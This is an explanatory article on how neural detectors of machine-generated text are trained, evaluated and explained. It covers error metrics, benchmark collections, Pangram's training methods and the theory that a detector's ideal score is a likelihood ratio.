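# Neural classifiers trained to detect machine-generated text, and how far their decisions can be explained

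## What a trained text detector is, and what it means to explain one

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text. Interest in detectors grew among teachers, editors and moderators once ChatGPT and its successors could write a passable essay, product review or news story in seconds. Many of the most accurate detectors are neural networks, which developers train on large numbers of texts labeled as human or machine. Training sets millions of numerical weights but doesn't produce reasons for the network's decisions. When a network flags an essay, its developers often cannot say exactly why, and the person who wrote the essay knows even less.

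Researchers have been trying for several years to find the reasons behind detectors' decisions. How far they can succeed depends partly on what we accept as an explanation.

### From a text to a verdict

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure. The detector takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a numerical score *s*. The text counts as machine-generated if *s* ≥ δ, where δ is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

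Detectors report scores on different scales. The contest rules in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) specify a score between 0 and 1 (PAN is a workshop series on digital text forensics). A score above 0.5 means machine, a score below 0.5 means human, and exactly 0.5 means that the system gives no answer. Raschka (2026), in *Building an AI Text Detector From Scratch*, uses a scale of 0 to 100 and warns that the score is the classifier's own estimate, based on its training texts, and not a general probability that AI wrote the text. This warning applies to trained detectors generally, so a score of 90 on an essay unlike anything in the training set does not mean a 90% chance that AI wrote it.

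Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. Dugan and colleagues found that the detectors they tested could reach the very high accuracies people cite only by wrongly flagging a large share of human texts. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged at least 16.9% of human texts at every threshold they tried.

A single score also reduces a wide range of cases to one scale. In a separate PAN task, systems sorted texts into six categories, including human drafts polished by a model and machine drafts edited by a person. The best system put 74% of the texts in the right category. Most research on explaining detectors concerns the simpler question of whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

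### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a teacher has 100 texts, 60 by people and 40 by a language model, and a detector with its threshold already set gives these results:

| | Flagged as machine | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 60 human texts | 3 | 57 |
| 40 machine texts | 36 | 4 |

The **false positive rate** is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags (3 out of 60, or 5%). The **true positive rate**, or recall, is the share of machine texts that it catches (36 out of 40, or 90%). Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%, then report the true positive rate, which they call accuracy. This makes detectors comparable because each one wrongly flags the same share of human texts.

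**F1** is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct (here 36 out of 39, or 92.3%). It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 91.1 here on a scale of 0 to 100. Some contests instead use macro-F1, which averages this score with the F1 for detecting human writing. That second score is 94.2 here, so macro-F1 is 92.7.

F1 changes with the mix of human and machine texts, even when the detector stays the same. With 80 human and 20 machine texts and unchanged error rates, the detector would wrongly flag 4 of the human texts and catch 18 of the machine ones, and F1 would fall to 85.7.

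**AUROC** does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one machine text and one human text, in which the machine text has the higher score. The 40 machine texts and 60 human ones make 2,400 pairs. If the machine text scores higher in 2,328 of them, the AUROC is 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

These measures can differ widely for the same detector. One entry in PAN's 2025 contest flagged every human text, a false positive rate of 100%, and still recorded an F1 of 90.6 and an AUROC of 0.864. Machine texts outnumbered human ones in the test set, so flagging everything lowered F1 only a little. AUROC depends on how a detector ranks texts, not on where its threshold lies, and this entry ranked them reasonably well. The false positive rate matters most to a student under suspicion. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*,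 note that Turnitin, a company whose detector many universities use, reports a rate below 1% for whole documents. Even a 1% rate would mean 500 wrong flags among 50,000 honest essays.

A detector's error rate also depends on the texts it is tested on. PAN's simple baseline, a classifier based on the frequencies of short word sequences, flagged 66 of the 1,277 human texts in the validation set, about 5%. On the contest's test texts, its average rate was 10.6%.

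### Three benchmark collections

Much of the evidence on how detectors behave comes from three collections of texts. RAID, which Dugan and colleagues released in 2024, contains almost 6.3 million texts in eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry, with output from 11 language models. It varies the settings that control how the models choose words, and it includes 11 "attacks", small changes such as misspellings or look-alike characters that could cause a detector to make mistakes.

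The COLING 2025 collection comes from a contest at a computational linguistics conference. The contest's organisers merged three older datasets into 610,767 English training texts (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*). The 73,941 English test texts come from other sources, including language-exam essays and peer reviews of scientific papers. A parallel track covers many more languages.

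*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the PAN-CLEF 2025 dataset, which covers nineteenth-century fiction, essays and news and includes texts by 14 language models imitating the style of human authors. The training set has 23,707 texts. The test set adds disguised texts, including some by a model instructed to write like a seven-year-old.

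PAN scheduled another round of its contest for 2026 (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026). The newest generators in the three collections date from the first half of 2025, so results on them are indirect evidence about the models people use now.

### Three ways to arrive at a score

A *neural detector* is a neural network trained on labelled human and machine texts that takes in a text and outputs a score. A *feature-based detector* measures features that a person has defined, such as sentence length or the share of words that occur only once, and feeds them to a classifier that has learned from labelled texts how to weigh them. A *zero-shot detector* computes its score from the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to the words of the text, so it needs no labelled training texts.

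The number of named features varies considerably between projects. Pudasaini and colleagues began with 38, covering vocabulary, grammar, readability and tone, and kept the 30 that helped most. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) uses 284 and reports strong performance across 30 language models and 10 kinds of text. Zero-shot methods look for text that is unusually predictable under a language model. Binoculars, a well-known example, uses two language models and compares how predictable the text is under one with how predictable the other model's predictions are under that same model. Dugan and colleagues classify such methods as "metric-based", and Wang and colleagues as "training-free".

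The families overlap. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) point out in *Machine Generated Text* that a feature-based detector may count parts of speech using a neural network to tag them, so it can inherit a neural network's weaknesses even when it doesn't appear to use one. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a PAN entry that combines a neural network's output with five measurements, such as average word length and punctuation frequency. Another entry takes word probabilities from the language model GPT-2, as a zero-shot method would, and then trains a classifier on statistics of them.

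Researchers also categorize the same system in different ways. The detector that came with Grover, a 2019 model for writing and spotting fake news, is a simple classifier on top of the generator. Crothers and colleagues discuss it as zero-shot, while *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) lists it under fine-tuning. It counts as a neural detector on the definitions above because it learns from labelled texts.

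### What "from scratch" can mean

The phrase "trained from scratch" is similarly confusing. In their survey, Jawahar and colleagues divide the field into "Classifiers trained from scratch", "Zero-shot classifier", "Fine-tuning NLM" (NLM stands for neural language model) and "Human-machine collaboration". Their main example of a classifier trained from scratch is a logistic regression, which is not a neural network. It uses a simple weighted sum of the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Detectors that start from a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa and train it further on the detection task are classed as fine-tuning. In the survey, "from scratch" roughly means starting without a pretrained language model.

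Training from scratch strictly means starting with random weights, but the phrase is also used loosely for any new classifier trained on labelled texts, including a fine-tuned one. Raschka's tutorial, published in August 2026, has "From Scratch" in its title. Raschka assembles the dataset, trains the classifier and builds the interface, but the network is a fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model.

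This distinction matters for explaining a detector. A network trained from random weights can only have learned its cues from the labelled texts, while a fine-tuned one also keeps what it learned about language beforehand, which can't be determined from the detection dataset alone.

### Two kinds of black box

"Black box" also has two meanings. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes a function that is too complicated for any human to understand from one that is proprietary. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) similarly defines a black box as one whose internals the observer either does not know or knows but cannot understand.

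Dugan and colleagues tested four commercial detectors that offer scores through a paid interface and allow no direct access to the model. They also tested detectors built on RoBERTa whose weights anyone can download. The weights alone don't show why one of these detectors gave a particular essay a high score. Publishing a commercial model would end the secrecy, but the model would still be too complex to explain from its weights alone.

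### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One way to deal with a model's complexity is to use a simpler model instead. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists the few types that researchers generally accept as readable: decision trees, sets of if-then rules, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs. When such a model is small, its calculation serves as the explanation. The alternative is to keep the complicated model and explain its output afterwards, often with an *attribution method*, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the score. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls these two approaches transparency and post-hoc explanation, and notes that the division is not absolute.

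The inputs to a feature-based detector have names, but the rule that combines them may be as hard to follow as a neural network. Pudasaini and colleagues applied SHAP, an attribution method, to their own feature-based models to see which measurements drove individual predictions. Even with a linear model over 284 features, a reader could look up any single weight but couldn't keep them all in mind. Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can handle at once.

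Rudin argues against explaining models after the fact. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, an explanation of a detector might attribute a decision to a word that ChatGPT uses often, when the network had responded to a sentence rhythm that tends to accompany that word.

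The explanations in such cases lack *faithfulness*. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation depicts the detector's behaviour. It distinguishes this from *usefulness*, which is how much the explanation improves a user's understanding of that behaviour. How convincing an explanation sounds is not evidence that it is faithful or useful.

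Rudin's argument proves that explanations after the fact are imperfect, but a partial explanation may still be enough for some purposes. Rudin prefers using a readable model instead, but that solution does not necessarily carry over to text. The claim that readable models usually lose little accuracy is strongest for data that already come as meaningful features, which essays do not.

### What an explanation is for

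Guidotti and colleagues observe that any black box is acceptable if nobody acts on its output. People who do act on it may want an explanation for quite different purposes.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults in a model. Guidotti and colleagues cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which worked on the available pictures but had nothing to do with the animals. Pudasaini and colleagues use explanations to test whether a text detector relies on signs of machine authorship or on quirks of one dataset. This requires *global* understanding, which means knowing how the model behaves across many texts. An explanation with some errors can still help a developer, who can test a suspicion with an experiment.

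A teacher or moderator with one flagged text needs something narrower, a *local* explanation of that verdict. Jawahar and colleagues imagine human raters who accept, modify or reject a detector's decisions once they can see the grounds for them. Schoenegger and colleagues give an example of possible grounds, a rule that the word "delve" leads the detector to classify a text as machine-generated in 70% of cases. A reader can weigh that against the rest of the essay. A wrong explanation does more harm here, because the reader usually can't run further tests and may act on a reason that played no part in the score.

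The writer may want to contest the flag. Crothers and colleagues make a related point about product reviews. Without a coherent explanation, people may suspect that a shop uses its detector to remove bad reviews of its own brand. A writer who learns what drove the score can respond to it, for instance by showing that the same habit runs through their essays from before ChatGPT existed. But an explanation cannot prove the writer's innocence. Rudin stresses that an explanation in this sense describes how a model works, not how the world works, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a false positive would only show what led the detector to the wrong answer.

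## How neural detectors are trained

Training sets the weights that determine a neural detector's answers, right or wrong. Developers collect human texts, have language models write matching machine texts, and adjust a network until its scores agree with the labels. They then choose a score threshold, and they repeat much of the work when new language models come out. One of the better documented examples is Pangram 4, a commercial detector that Pangram Labs released in July 2026.

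### The detectors of 2019

Grover, a 2019 model that generates fake news, helped set the pattern for training neural detectors. The classifier attached to it was trained on real and generated articles. It told Grover's articles from real ones with 92% accuracy, while the best of the other detectors tested reached 73%, so the generator seemed to be the best detector of its own output.

Later that year OpenAI released a detector for its language model GPT-2. To build it, OpenAI took RoBERTa, a model that Facebook had pretrained to fill in missing words, and fine-tuned it on web pages and GPT-2 output. The detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest version of GPT-2, so a good detector did not need to share a network with the generator. This mattered more as companies put the leading generators behind paid interfaces, because outsiders could not download those networks to add a layer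 to them.

Later detectors have mostly kept OpenAI's design. Developers replaced RoBERTa with larger language models, chose the training texts more carefully and added output from newer generators. Newer detectors are now much more accurate than older ones. According to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts in a test where Pangram made almost no errors.

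### Human texts and their machine doubles

Training starts with texts that people certainly wrote. Any web page published since late 2022 may contain machine text, so developers prefer older writing. Pangram uses commercially licensed texts from 2021 or earlier. The cut-off keeps machine text from being mislabeled as human, but it also excludes examples of how people write now. The company acknowledges it will have to adjust as the language changes.

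The machine texts need more care because they can differ from the human texts in ways unrelated to authorship. If the human texts were mostly restaurant reviews and the machine texts mostly school essays, a network could separate them by vocabulary alone and learn nothing about machine authorship. It could do the same with length if the machine texts were shorter on average. A cue that separates the classes in one dataset but is not a general sign of machine authorship is called a *shortcut*.

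Developers remove the most obvious shortcuts by pairing human texts with similar AI texts. For every human text, Pangram generates an "AI double" with the same length, tone and topic. The technique goes back to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), which calls the doubles "synthetic mirrors". *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026) describes detection as author identification. The doubles fit that idea because when two texts have the same subject and length, most of the remaining differences come from how each author wrote.

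*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of the procedure from outside the company. The study collected 10,000 texts and kept the 2,260 English ones that were 50 to 250 words long. GPT 5.4 wrote a short summary of each text, then wrote a new text from the summary, with an instruction to match the original word count. Working from a summary keeps the content but loses most of the original wording.

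The researchers also kept each human text and its machine-generated version together, in either the training set or the test set. If they had separated a pair, a network could have trained on a human text about a lost dog and then been tested on the machine version. Anything it had learned about that story would have distorted the result.

Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, used a similar method on a very large scale. They gathered about a billion tokens of human writing from ten datasets, including blogs, essays, news articles, tweets and Reddit posts. They then prompted twenty-one language models either to rewrite one of these texts or to write a new one based on some of its features. The models produced 1.9 billion tokens.

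Gromadzki and colleagues used four settings for how randomly the language models selected words, which made the output more varied. They also supplied the opening of each reply so that they could easily extract the text they wanted. If phrases such as "Here is the rewritten post" had remained, the detector could have identified machine text from them alone. For the main training set, they drew only 100 million tokens from the whole collection, with equal amounts of human and machine text and equal amounts from each language model.

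Mirroring matches a double to its original only in the respects that the prompt specifies. If the human texts come from web pages and contain odd line breaks or fragments of menus, their doubles will probably lack them, and a network can use that difference to tell the two apart. Adding more datasets doesn't always help, and *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) warns that combining them can encourage shortcuts. The team's entry in the PAN contest used small networks to select suitable texts from three datasets.

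Detectors need separate training examples for documents that a person and a model wrote together. Ronacher's *Interpreting Pangram* (2026) explains that Pangram's developers also have a language model edit parts of the human texts, so that the detector can learn what co-written passages look like.

### From a text to a probability

A neural network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network's first layer turns each token number into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The following layers update each token's vector based on the other tokens. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, they do this through *attention*, which updates each vector with a weighted average of the others, using weights the network computes from the text.

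At the end, the detector needs a single vector *h* for the whole text. It can average the token vectors or use the vector of one particular token, such as the last. The classification layer then turns *h* into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. Adding *b* gives the *logit*, z = w·h + b, which can be any number. The sigmoid function converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5.

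Suppose *h* has only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.4 and a constant of 0.6. The logit is 3 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 4.6, so the detector's estimated probability p that a machine wrote the text is 0.99.

This last layer is a linear model, so anyone with access to the detector can list how much each entry of *h* contributes to the score. But the entries are not labeled. The first one added 3 to the logit, and we can't tell from the calculation whether it measures sentence rhythm, formality or some mixture of properties with no English name.

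Gromadzki and colleagues score each token separately because real documents often mix human and machine passages. Their base models process text from left to right, so an early token's vector contains no information about the words that follow it. They therefore join the last token's vector, which summarizes the whole text, to every other token's vector before the classification layer.

### The loss

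Before training, the classification layer's scores are no better than guesses. Training improves them by reducing a quantity called the *loss*, which measures how badly a score fits the label. The usual choice for two classes is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The label *y* is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one, so one of the two terms is always zero. If a machine wrote the text in the example, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If a person wrote it, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. A score of 0.5, which favors neither label, gives a loss of 0.69 in both cases. Confident mistakes therefore add heavily to the total loss. If a detector gives 999 right answers and one wrong one, all with the same confidence as in the example, the wrong answer accounts for almost a third of the total.

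The training program computes the average loss on a small batch of texts, moves each adjustable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch. How far the weights move depends on the slope of the loss, which is p − y with respect to the logit. The slope is −0.01 for the confident right answer and 0.99 for the confident wrong one, so the mistake has 99 times as much influence on the correction. The correction also spreads back through the earlier layers unless the developers have frozen them.

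A detector can learn any cue that lowers the loss on its training texts, whether or not that cue is a good reason to classify a text as machine-generated. The score that minimizes the loss also depends on the mixture of texts the developers chose.

### Retraining on the mistakes

The first round of training goes quickly. According to Pangram, reaching 98% accuracy isn't difficult, because most machine writing is easy to recognize. But a detector that accurate would still misjudge one document in 50. Emi and Spero found that beyond a certain point, more random examples stop helping. The network already classifies most of them correctly, so the slope of the loss on them is small and they hardly change the weights.

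Emi and Spero's solution is *hard negative mining*. A "negative" here is a human text, and a hard one is a human text that the detector wrongly flags. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first detector on human texts and their doubles.
2. Run it on a large pool of other human texts and collect the ones it flags.
3. Generate a double of each flagged text.
4. Add the flagged texts and their doubles to the training set, and train again.

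Pangram repeats this cycle several times. The machine-written doubles are essential to it. Suppose the first detector flags many formal hotel reviews written by people. If the developers added only those reviews to the training set, the network could reduce its loss by treating every formal hotel review as human, and it would then miss the machine-written ones. When the doubles are added too, that no longer works, and the network has to find a finer difference.

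As the detector improves, each cycle finds fewer mistakes to learn from. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 10,000 of a million human-written texts, but one with a rate of 0.01% flags only 100. The method therefore needs very large amounts of text that is certain to be human-written. Emi and Spero report its benefits for "high-data domains such as reviews".

The figures for a later version suggest that some kinds of writing remain harder to classify than others. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, May 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.01% on Amazon reviews and 0.49% on poetry, or about 63 of 12,769 poems. It also distinguishes between tests on unused texts from the training datasets and tests on texts from entirely new sources. The first kind shows how well the model fits its data, and a low error rate there may partly reflect shortcuts that wouldn't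 work elsewhere.

### Choosing the threshold

To set the threshold, developers run the detector on human-written texts not used in training and choose a score that only an acceptable share of them exceed. For a false positive rate of 1% on 10,000 texts, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed.

Setting a threshold for a very low false positive rate requires a large pool of human texts. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents detectors for mathematical papers, sets thresholds at a false positive rate of 0.005%, or one human text in 20,000. A pool of 1,000 human texts would be too small for this, because a single false positive would already be a rate of 0.1%.

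A developer can also keep the threshold fixed and shift the logits. Pangram did this in version 3.1, in January 2026, to make false positives less likely. If a developer subtracts 2 from every logit, a text with an original logit of 2 scores 0.5 instead of 0.88. The AUROC doesn't change because the texts stay in the same order.

Some detectors use several thresholds. Pangram 3.3 labels a text as human up to a score of 0.25, as lightly AI-assisted between 0.25 and 0.5, as moderately AI-assisted between 0.5 and 0.75, and as AI from 0.75 upwards.

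### Pangram 4 and its three headline figures

Pangram 4 combines these methods with a larger network. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) describes the company's main detector as a fine-tuned language model that uses no measures of word predictability and no hand-made features. The new model is six times the size of the previous one, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Training took four days on eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Pangram 4*, a guide from eesel, which sells AI writing software. That is 768 chip-hours. Pangram has not named the language model it fine-tuned.

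The detector has more outputs than the simple design with one score. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, takes the details from Pangram's model card. The main network is a sparse mixture of experts, which means that only some of its parts are active for any given token. Four classification layers use its output:

- One estimates how much AI was involved in a passage, on a scale with 15 classes.
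- One labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated.
- One estimates whether the passage is a mixture.
- One has four classes that concern "humanizers", programs that disguise machine text.

With more than two classes, developers usually replace the sigmoid with a function called softmax, which gives each class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

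Pangram 4 splits a long document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and scores each one. It then joins the token labels using a *conditional random field*, a model that chooses the most plausible sequence of labels instead of choosing each label separately. A final step moves the boundaries between labels to the ends of sentences. As a result, a paragraph can receive one label on its own and another inside a longer document. To explain why Pangram 4 flagged a paragraph, one would have to consider the surrounding text and the later steps as well as the network.

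The resulting score is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted", and is not itself a probability. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.7, although no label has a probability of 0.7.

Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, summarize the detector's performance in three figures, and it would be easy to read them as results of a single test. Kharisma's review lists the test sets separately:

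| Figure | Test set |
|---|---|
| False positive rate: 0.0041% | 1,000,000 English texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages |
| False negative rate (machine texts missed): 0.3396% | 519,993 texts from 26 language models |
| AUROC: 0.9916 | "Pangram's own corpus", with no further details |

The first rate corresponds to about 41 wrong flags and the second to about 1,766 missed texts.

The reported AUROC of 0.9916 must come from texts outside the first two test sets. On those two sets, 99.9959% of the human texts scored below the threshold and 99.6604% of the machine texts reached it. If we pick one text of each kind at random, the chance that both are on the correct side is 0.999959 × 0.996604, or about 0.9966. The machine text has the higher score in every such pair, so the AUROC for these scores would be at least 0.9966, even if the detector ranked all the other pairs wrongly.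 The reported figure is lower, so Pangram 4 must have ranked the texts in the third test less well.

The two error rates also apply only to English. Across 18 languages, Pangram 4 missed 1.24% of machine texts, and it missed 5.32% of those in Urdu. The miss rate varied less between generators, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.605% for Grok 4.3. The company made these measurements itself, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also found very few flags in an outside check, 2 on 20,100 control web pages.

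### Random weights or a pretrained model

Pangram 4 began as a language model, but developers can also train a detector from random weights. *Automatic Detection of Gen-AI Texts* (March 2026) compares four networks that apparently started this way, since the description of their design includes no pretrained weights.

The simplest of the four architectures is a multilayer perceptron, which pools the token vectors regardless of order and passes the result through ordinary layers. The second is a convolutional network, which applies small filters to short runs of neighboring tokens and keeps each filter's strongest response. The third, based on the MobileNet design, uses a type of convolution that needs less computation, and keeps the average responses as well as the strongest. The fourth is a transformer that takes in up to 1,024 tokens.

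The researchers trained the networks on English texts from the COLING 2025 collection and tested each one on 60 texts. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

| Network | Accuracy | Human texts passed | Machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 85.0% | 34 of 35 | 17 of 25 |
| Convolutional network | 70.0% | 0 of 18 | 42 of 42 |
| MobileNet-based network | 91.7% | 15 of 18 | 40 of 42 |
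| Transformer | 88.3% | 36 of 37 | 17 of 23 |

The convolutional network flagged every text as machine-generated, so its 70% accuracy is the share of machine texts in its test set. The MobileNet-based network got two more texts right than the transformer, but that difference is too small to mean much, especially as the two were tested on different mixes of human and machine texts. Two of the networks also scored 100% on a set of Italian texts, but that set contained only machine texts, so a network that flagged everything would have scored the same. The study does show that fairly small networks can learn a good deal from labelled texts alone.

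Gromadzki and colleagues, by contrast, froze all the weights of 16 pretrained language models and trained only the classification layer. Their best detector used Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14.7 billion weights. The method joins two of Phi-4's vectors, each with 5,120 entries, so training adjusted only 10,241 numbers. This detector classified 99.6% of the tokens in the test set correctly. The other 15 all reached at least 99.3%, including those built on models with only about 3 billion weights.

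Since the weights were frozen, the vectors must have contained the necessary information before the detector's training began. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word at every token, and over a huge collection of text it can do this well only if its vectors capture grammar, tone, topic and how sentences usually continue. A "human" or "machine" label provides at most one bit of information for an entire text. A network with random weights has to learn about both language and authorship from those labels, while a pretrained one only needs to learn how its existing vectors differ between the two classes.

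The 99.6% figure is calculated over tokens, so long texts have more weight than short ones. The test texts came from the same 21 language models and the same prompt templates as the training texts, and Gromadzki and colleagues expect lower performance on unfamiliar or heavily paraphrased text. They compare their result with 88.0% for a leading open-source detector, but that figure is calculated over whole texts, and the detector could process only the first 768 tokens of each.

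They also tested the idea behind Grover by training 20 language models to recognize their own output among human texts and texts by other models. The models' accuracy ranged from about 78% to 92%. They then added a detector for one more model and flagged a text if any of the 21 detectors did. This combination caught 98.8% of machine texts, but the reported figures imply that it also flagged about 61% of human ones, because a false alarm from any one detector was enough. A single detector trained on output from all the models did far better and needed much less computing.

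The approaches also differ in how much computation they need. A small network that starts with random weights needs little to train and run, but it learns only from its labelled texts. A frozen language model needs very little training, but in use the detector must still run every text through billions of weights. Adjusting the language model's own weights takes even more computation, and Pangram 4's 768 chip-hours don't include the much larger amount used to pretrain its base model.

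The March study and the one by Gromadzki and colleagues used different texts and different measures, so it is uncertain how much pretraining helps. A bigger base model does not always make a better detector. Kharisma notes that on the DetectRL benchmark, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored an F1 of 99.75, while Pangram 4 scored 96.93. RoBERTa is far smaller, but it probably had the advantage of training on texts from that benchmark.

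### Retraining for new language models

A detector's training set starts to go out of date as soon as the next language model comes out. Pangram expects its detector to work on many new models because they tend to inherit their predecessors' style, but it doesn't always. For *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), researchers had GPT 5.4 write its own versions of 100 scientific abstracts from 2010, shortly after the model's release. Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of these versions as fully human. Pangram acknowledged that its detector was missing text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models, and in May 2026 it released version 3.3, which did much better on GPT 5.4's abstracts.

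A small amount of new training data can greatly increase the share of machine-generated text that a detector catches. *SnapJudge* added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data for each detector. At the same strict threshold, the share of GPT-6 Astra's mathematical proofs caught rose from 39.5% to 78.9% in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, and from 27.4% to 64.5% in plain text. Pangram 4 caught only 8.4% of the LaTeX proofs, even counting those it labelled as mixed, though the company lists text full of mathematical notation as outside the detector's main scope.

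Frequent retraining also makes explanations go out of date. Each new version has different weights, so a correct explanation of why Pangram 3.2 flagged an essay may be wrong for Pangram 3.3, even if both give the essay the same score. Smaller updates can also change a detector's predictions. Five days after releasing Pangram 3.3, the company fixed a bug and told users that up to 3% of predictions might change.

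## What theory says a trained detector computes

Training reduces a detector's loss, and the scores that would minimize that loss can be derived exactly. Real detectors only approximate these scores, but the derivation shows what a score measures and why a correct verdict may have no short explanation.

### The ideal score

Take one text, *x*. Suppose machines produce it with probability M(x) and people with probability H(x), and let π be the share of machine texts in the training mixture. The text then turns up with a machine label at a rate of πM(x) and with a human label at a rate of (1 − π)H(x). If the detector gives it a score of p, it adds this much to the average cross-entropy loss:

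−[πM(x) × ln p + (1 − π)H(x) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to p is zero, which happens at

p = πM(x) ÷ [πM(x) + (1 − π)H(x)]

According to theory, a trained detector computes the probability that a machine wrote a given text, assuming the text came from the training mixture of human and machine writing. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this result for equal shares of real and generated data in *Generative Adversarial Nets*.

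Suppose the one-line review "Great product, works as expected" makes up 30 of every million machine reviews and 10 of every million human ones. If the training set has equal numbers of both, the ideal score is 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.75. If it has nine human reviews for every machine one, the ideal score for the same review is 30 ÷ (30 + 90), or 0.25.

The logit separates these two influences. It equals the logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so for the ideal detector

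logit = ln[π ÷ (1 − π)] + ln[M(x) ÷ H(x)]

The first term, the *prior log-odds*, depends only on the mixture and is zero when the shares are equal. The second, the *log ratio*, is the evidence in the text. *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference* (2021) derives the same formula for classes of any size. In the review example, the log ratio is ln 3, about 1.1, in both mixtures, while the prior log-odds fall from 0 to −2.2. Subtracting a constant from every logit, as Pangram did in version 3.1, therefore has the same effect as assuming that machine texts are rarer.

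The result requires unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and training that reaches the minimum loss. In practice, almost no essay appears twice in a training set, so a network must estimate the ratio for a new essay from what it learned on others. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026), which trains a network to distinguish two simulators of particle collisions, accordingly treats its logit as an approximation.

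Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, found a way to check whether text detectors learn something about this ratio. If a detector's score contains the log ratio, it can be used to correct the language model that wrote the machine texts, by raising or lowering the probability of each text to match human writing. On news articles, this correction lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, from 14.89 to about 12.4. An ordinary language model with about as many weights as the model and detector combined reached only 13.92.

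The same detectors rated random strings of tokens as more human than real text. Neither training class contained such strings, so training had not corrected their scores.

### Two hundred small reasons

The log ratio for a whole text can be broken down into contributions from its tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, write a language model's output this way, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, do the same for human writing. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

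ln[M(x) ÷ H(x)] = the sum, over all tokens, of ln[M(token | earlier tokens) ÷ H(token | earlier tokens)]

Suppose a text has 200 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.03. A machine was about 3% more likely than a person to choose a token with that ratio. One such token would raise the probability of machine authorship from 50% to only 50.75%. But the log ratios of all 200 tokens add up to 6, which at equal priors gives odds of about 403 to 1, or a probability of 99.75%. If ten average tokens had instead provided no evidence, the probability would still be 99.67%.

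The table shows how the result changes with the length of the text and with the share of machine texts among those the detector sees:

| Tokens | Total log ratio | Confidence at equal priors | Confidence if 1 text in 100 is by a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
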